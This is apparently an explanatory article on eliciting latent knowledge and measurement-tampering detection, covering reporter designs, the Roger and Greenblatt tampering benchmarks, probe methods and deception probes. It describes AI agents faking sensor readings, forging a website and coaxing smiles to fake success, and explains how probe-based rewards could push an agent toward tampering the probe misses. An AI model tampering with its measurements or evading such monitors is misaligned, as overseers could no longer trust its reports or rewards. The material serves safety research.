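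Christiano and colleagues argue that a predictor could hardly get the second video right without representing the swap in some form. That argument is weaker for happiness, because owners in the household example are equally likely to smile on request whatever their mood. Tracking mood therefore doesn't help a model predict the camera image after a request. It would help only if the owner's mood affected later images.

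To find out what the predictor represents, engineers could add a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would answer correctly in all of those cases. The *direct translator* translates what the predictor represents about the diamond into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude.

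The table shows the probability each kind of reporter would give that the household assistant's owner is happy, if the evaluator always assumes the assistant helped.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant helps and the owner smiles | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| The assistant helps and the owner does not smile | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| The assistant asks and the owner smiles | 0.30 | 0.97 |
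| The assistant asks and the owner does not smile | 0.30 | 0.31 |

If the training cases contain only help, the answers don't favour either reporter. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better. Similarly, in Arbital's example, the concept "what the labeller takes for a strawberry" fit the labels better than the concept "strawberry".

### Why better labels and penalties may not be enough

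Christiano and colleagues test proposals on paper. One person suggests a training method, and another looks for any possible case, however unlikely, in which it would produce the wrong reporter.

In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while a watcher checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the watcher gives a wrong answer, and training corrects it.

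However, training might correct it by making it simulate a more thorough person, who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter would label the operator's tricks as accurately as the direct translator does. It would still miss an attack that relies on facts about transistors that no person understands, because even a perfectly thorough person would see nothing suspicious. Teaching people more physics would help only if they could keep up with what the predictor learns.

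Another proposal is to penalise a reporter for all the computation needed before it can answer, both the predictor's and its own. The predictor presumably works out what happens in the room before it works out what the camera will show, so the direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond, while the human simulator has to wait for the video.

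In the counterexample, a thief first alters the camera so that it will show a safe diamond whatever happens, and only later decides whether to steal the diamond. Once the camera is altered, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, though the thief has not yet decided whether to take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish *either* that the diamond is safe *or* that people will think so can answer sooner than the direct translator, but it will also call the diamond safe when the thief has taken it.

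Christiano and colleagues consider several more proposals, including penalties for complicated reporters and for inconsistent answers, and find a possible failure for each. Christiano still put the chance that some method works in every case at about 50%. A possible failure is also weak evidence of what ordinary training would produce. Real networks might learn the direct translator most of the time, and experimenters can test this by building cases where they know the truth and the measurements are wrong.

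### A test with hidden answers

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). Each of their examples consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements, and a true answer that the researchers kept out of training. The measurements always match the truth in the *trusted* examples but may not in the *untrusted* ones. An example whose measurements are all positive is a *real positive* if the target holds and a *fake positive* if it does not.

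| Dataset | Target | Measurements | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond object is still in a list after some Python code runs | The greatest shine and hardness in the list, and whether its printed contents include "Diamond" | 25,000 |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story reaches its profit target | Three checks by an auditor | 3,825 |
| Text properties | A text meets a condition that triggers certain edits | Three features of the edited text | 5,313 |
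| Function correctness | A short program is correct | 5 to 10 test cases | 113,560 |

In one fake positive from the diamond data, the code removes the diamond, leaves a rock of the same hardness, and rewrites the functions that report shine and contents. In one of the stories, the AI forges its bank's website. A fake positive can also be an innocent mistake, such as a program that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first, which passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

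The researchers generated these examples themselves, so no agent had learned to tamper. GPT-4 supplied the true answers for the stories and the text properties, which makes the "target" in those two datasets another model's judgement.

For each dataset, Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, including the false ones. They then tried to turn it into a detector without using the hidden answers, mostly by training a probe on its internal state. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen real positive ranks above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. (Researchers call this measure AUROC, and the later studies of probes use it too.)

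The obvious approach is to train a probe on the trusted examples and hope that it learns to detect the target. On the stories, probes trained this way scored well below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate tampering as more likely to be genuine success than real success was. They had learned something from the easy cases that gave wrong answers in the hard ones.

### Using measurements that disagree

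*Probing for evidence of tampering* relies on attempts that fail. If one measurement indicates a diamond and another does not, something has probably interfered with them. The researchers train a probe only on these inconsistent examples and the trusted ones, where they know that nobody tampered, to tell the two apart. They then run it on untrusted examples whose measurements are all positive, and treat a high tampering score as a sign that the measurements were faked.

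The diamond data contain about 3,000 inconsistent examples for the probe to learn from. The method requires that the model represent failed tampering much as it represents successful tampering, and that inconsistency be a sign of tampering. Inconsistency is not a sign of tampering in the function data, because code with an honest bug often passes some tests and fails others.

*Probing after concept erasure* tries to remove the measurements from the model's internal state, so that a probe has to use something else. That state is a list of numbers, *z*. The researchers average it over the untrusted examples with all-positive measurements, average it again over the other untrusted examples, and call the difference *d*. They then subtract the part of each state that lies along *d*:

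erased state = *z* − (*z* · *n*) *n*, where *n* is *d* divided by its length

Finally, they train a probe to predict the measurements from the erased states of the trusted examples.

Suppose the state has only two numbers. The first is 1 if all the measurements will be positive, and the second is 1 if the diamond is there. A real positive is then (1, 1), a fake positive is (1, 0) and an ordinary theft is (0, 0). A probe trained on trusted examples, which are all real positives or ordinary thefts, could use either number to tell them apart. With four real positives for every fake one, as in the diamond data, *d* is (1, 0.8). Erasing it leaves a single scale, with real positives at 0.16, ordinary thefts at 0 and fake positives at −0.62. Because real positives are above ordinary thefts on this scale, a probe trained on the trusted examples ranks the fakes last.

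If only one positive in 50 were fake, real positives would be just 0.014 above ordinary thefts, and a little noise could hide the difference. This may explain a result from Roger and colleagues, who varied the proportions in the diamond data and found that erasure did better than the other methods only where fakes were common relative to real positives.

### How well the probes did

The tamper probing scores on the first two datasets come from *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), which quotes the original results and also reports a rerun of the method. The second column shows how well the underlying models predicted individual measurements, again on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

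| Dataset | Predicting measurements | Tamper probing, 2023 | Tamper probing, 2025 rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.985 |
| Generated stories | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.961 |
| Text properties | 0.84 | Better than simple baselines | Not run |
| Function correctness | 0.77 | Worse than simple baselines | Not run |

Daniels and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of scores directly, because small differences in how they trained the underlying model may explain the gap. Concept erasure also beat the simple baselines on the diamond code and the stories, but it scored lower than tamper probing on the stories and failed on the functions.

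To estimate the best possible result, Roger and colleagues trained a probe on the hidden answers. On the stories it was nearly perfect, and no other method came close. Their paper is inconsistent about how close the other methods came to the probe on the diamond data. In their online summary, *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, they say more cautiously that no technique came close to training on the true answers.

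A score of 0.95 means that the probe ranks a fake above a real positive in 5% of random pairs. Using the probe in practice also requires a cut-off. On the diamond data, the researchers set one from the spread of the scores alone, aiming to let through 5% of the fakes, and 3.8% got through. With ten fakes for every 40 real positives, that cut-off would reduce the share of fakes among accepted examples from 20% to about 1%, or to 2% if it also rejected half of the real ones. So even an imperfect probe could remove most of the fakes from a reward signal, as long as the fakes stay the same.

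It is less clear that the probe was reading the target. The researchers excluded cases from the diamond evaluation if the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have been positive even without it. They did this because detecting tampering and detecting diamonds are both useful for discouraging tampering. But this means a probe could score well by detecting tampering alone. A similar probe in the household assistant might flag every requested smile, including those of owners who were happy anyway.

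The models may also have relied on shallow patterns. When Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters, the models predicted measurements almost as well and the detection scores hardly changed. The researchers took this as a hint that the models were mostly finding regularities in the generated data and using little of what they had already learned about code. A model could do that without tracking the diamond through the program.

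The poor result on functions has at least two possible explanations. The model predicted test results badly, so it may never have represented whether a program was correct. Or it may have represented correctness in a form that the methods could not find, since they had no examples of failed tampering to learn from.

### When an agent leaves no failed attempts

A competent agent might never leave inconsistent measurements behind. Daniels and colleagues tested a method that does not need them. It trains two classifiers to agree on every trusted example, then gives them unlabelled untrusted examples and rewards them for disagreeing more confidently about the ones where they already differ most. This is meant to make one classifier track the measurements and the other track the diamond.

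On the diamond data, this came within about 0.01 of tamper probing. On the stories, it scored lower than tamper probing but well above the other methods compared. The researchers needed no labels on untrusted examples to tell the classifiers apart, because tampering only makes a missing diamond look present. The classifier that outputs "no" where they disagree should therefore be the one that tracks whether the diamond is there.

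The method requires a rough minimum for how often the two concepts give different answers, which people may not know. The classifiers can also differ on something irrelevant, such as the style of a story, while both still classify the trusted examples correctly. One of them could likewise turn out to be the human simulator, since the simulator agrees with the direct translator on the trusted cases and differs from it elsewhere.

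### Probes for truth and deception in larger models

Later studies have mostly looked for truth or deception in general, which would be more useful than a new probe for every vault. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), researchers gave the language model Gemma 2 9B the same statement twice, once after telling it to pretend to be honest and once after telling it to pretend to be deceptive. They trained probes to tell the two cases apart and tested them on ten datasets of deceptive behaviour. Differences in the subject matter and structure of the training statements explained only 2.5% of the variation in the probes' performance. To choose the best single probe, though, the researchers used 50 labelled examples from each of three of the test datasets, so someone had to know already which of those answers were deceptive.

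Because the statement is the same both times, such a probe can learn only what the instruction changes inside the model. That may be deception or something closer to playing a part. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites scores of 0.96 to 0.999 for probes trained on contrasting instructions and tested on strategic deception that was not in their training data. It also cites a score of 0.374, worse than guessing, for a case where researchers prompted a model to deceive.

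Probes often lose accuracy outside familiar data, and how much they lose depends on what changes. The probes for intent in *Latent Undertow* (2026) scored 0.998 on data like their training data. When the researchers held out each of 29 datasets in turn, the best type of probe averaged 0.918 on the held-out datasets where they could calculate the score. The share of pairs ranked wrongly therefore rose about 40-fold, from 0.2% to 8.2%. The researchers concluded that the probes had learned a mixture of intent and surface features of particular datasets.

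Probes for whether a model's answer is correct show a similar pattern. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), probes trained on one set of mathematics problems also worked on another, but those trained on logic puzzles did not work reliably on mathematics. The probes in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) stayed well above chance on new programming benchmarks and on kinds of problem they weren't trained on. This is more encouraging than the 2023 result on functions, though the earlier methods had to work without correct answers for the hard cases.

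A probe can be accurate without having found the concept it is named after. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that probes often classify well while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) offers a way to check for this by training probes for judgements in Llama 3.1 70B on six tasks and comparing the directions they use inside the model. Probes trained with labels mostly used unrelated directions, as if each had found something particular to its task. Probes trained without labels, on pairs of opposite answers to the same question, used similar directions and in several cases carried over to new tasks almost perfectly.

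That similarity suggests that the model has some general feature of judgement. But the directions matched only up to a change of sign. A method without labels can find a line along which two answers differ, but not which end means "true", so someone has to determine that using examples they are sure about. On those examples, what is true and what people believe are the same, which is the difficulty Christiano and colleagues began with. A probe that detects "people would call this true" could pass most of these tests, because the researchers already know the answers. Distinguishing it from a probe that detects truth would take questions that nearly everyone gets wrong and the model gets right.

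### What training does to a probe

None of these scores shows what happens when training changes the model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a result by Taufeeque and colleagues in which a deception probe scored 0.261 after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The training never used the probe, so it didn't directly reward the model for defeating it.

A score that low is worse than having no probe. Reversing the probe's outputs would raise the score to 0.739, so the internal state still carried some information about deception, but the direction the probe read now meant roughly the opposite. Using the old probe as a reward would favour the deceptive answer in about 74% of pairs. It is unclear how common such reversals are. *The Truth Was Never Gone* compared models trained by reward to deceive with models told to deceive, and an apparent difference in one case did not recur in matched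 pairs from other model families.

Using the probe as part of the reward would add another pressure, favoring tampering that the probe misses. Suppose 96% of an agent's tampering uses a method that the probe always catches, and 4% uses a method that it never catches. Before training, the probe catches 96% of tampering. If training then rewards only what gets past the probe, the second method replaces the first, until the probe catches none. This can happen without any change in what the probe responds to. Roger and colleagues tested their detectors on fixed examples, without this pressure, so their scores describe detection before such training.

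Retraining the probe as the agent changes might keep it accurate, but tamper probing would gradually run out of inconsistent measurements to train on. An agent penalized for inconsistent measurements learns to avoid them, either by giving up tampering or by getting better at it. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could write new examples of partial tampering, or that engineers could train a copy of the agent with a weaker penalty for inconsistency and let it tamper somewhere harmless.

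For the household assistant, a useful example of partial tampering would be the owner smiling at the assistant's request, then sending a friend a gloomy message an hour later. Engineers could collect such cases by having a copy of the assistant ask for smiles but leave the owner's messages alone. If the deployed assistant also learned to suggest cheerful messages, the probe would have to detect tampering with both signals after being trained only on cases in which the smile alone was false.
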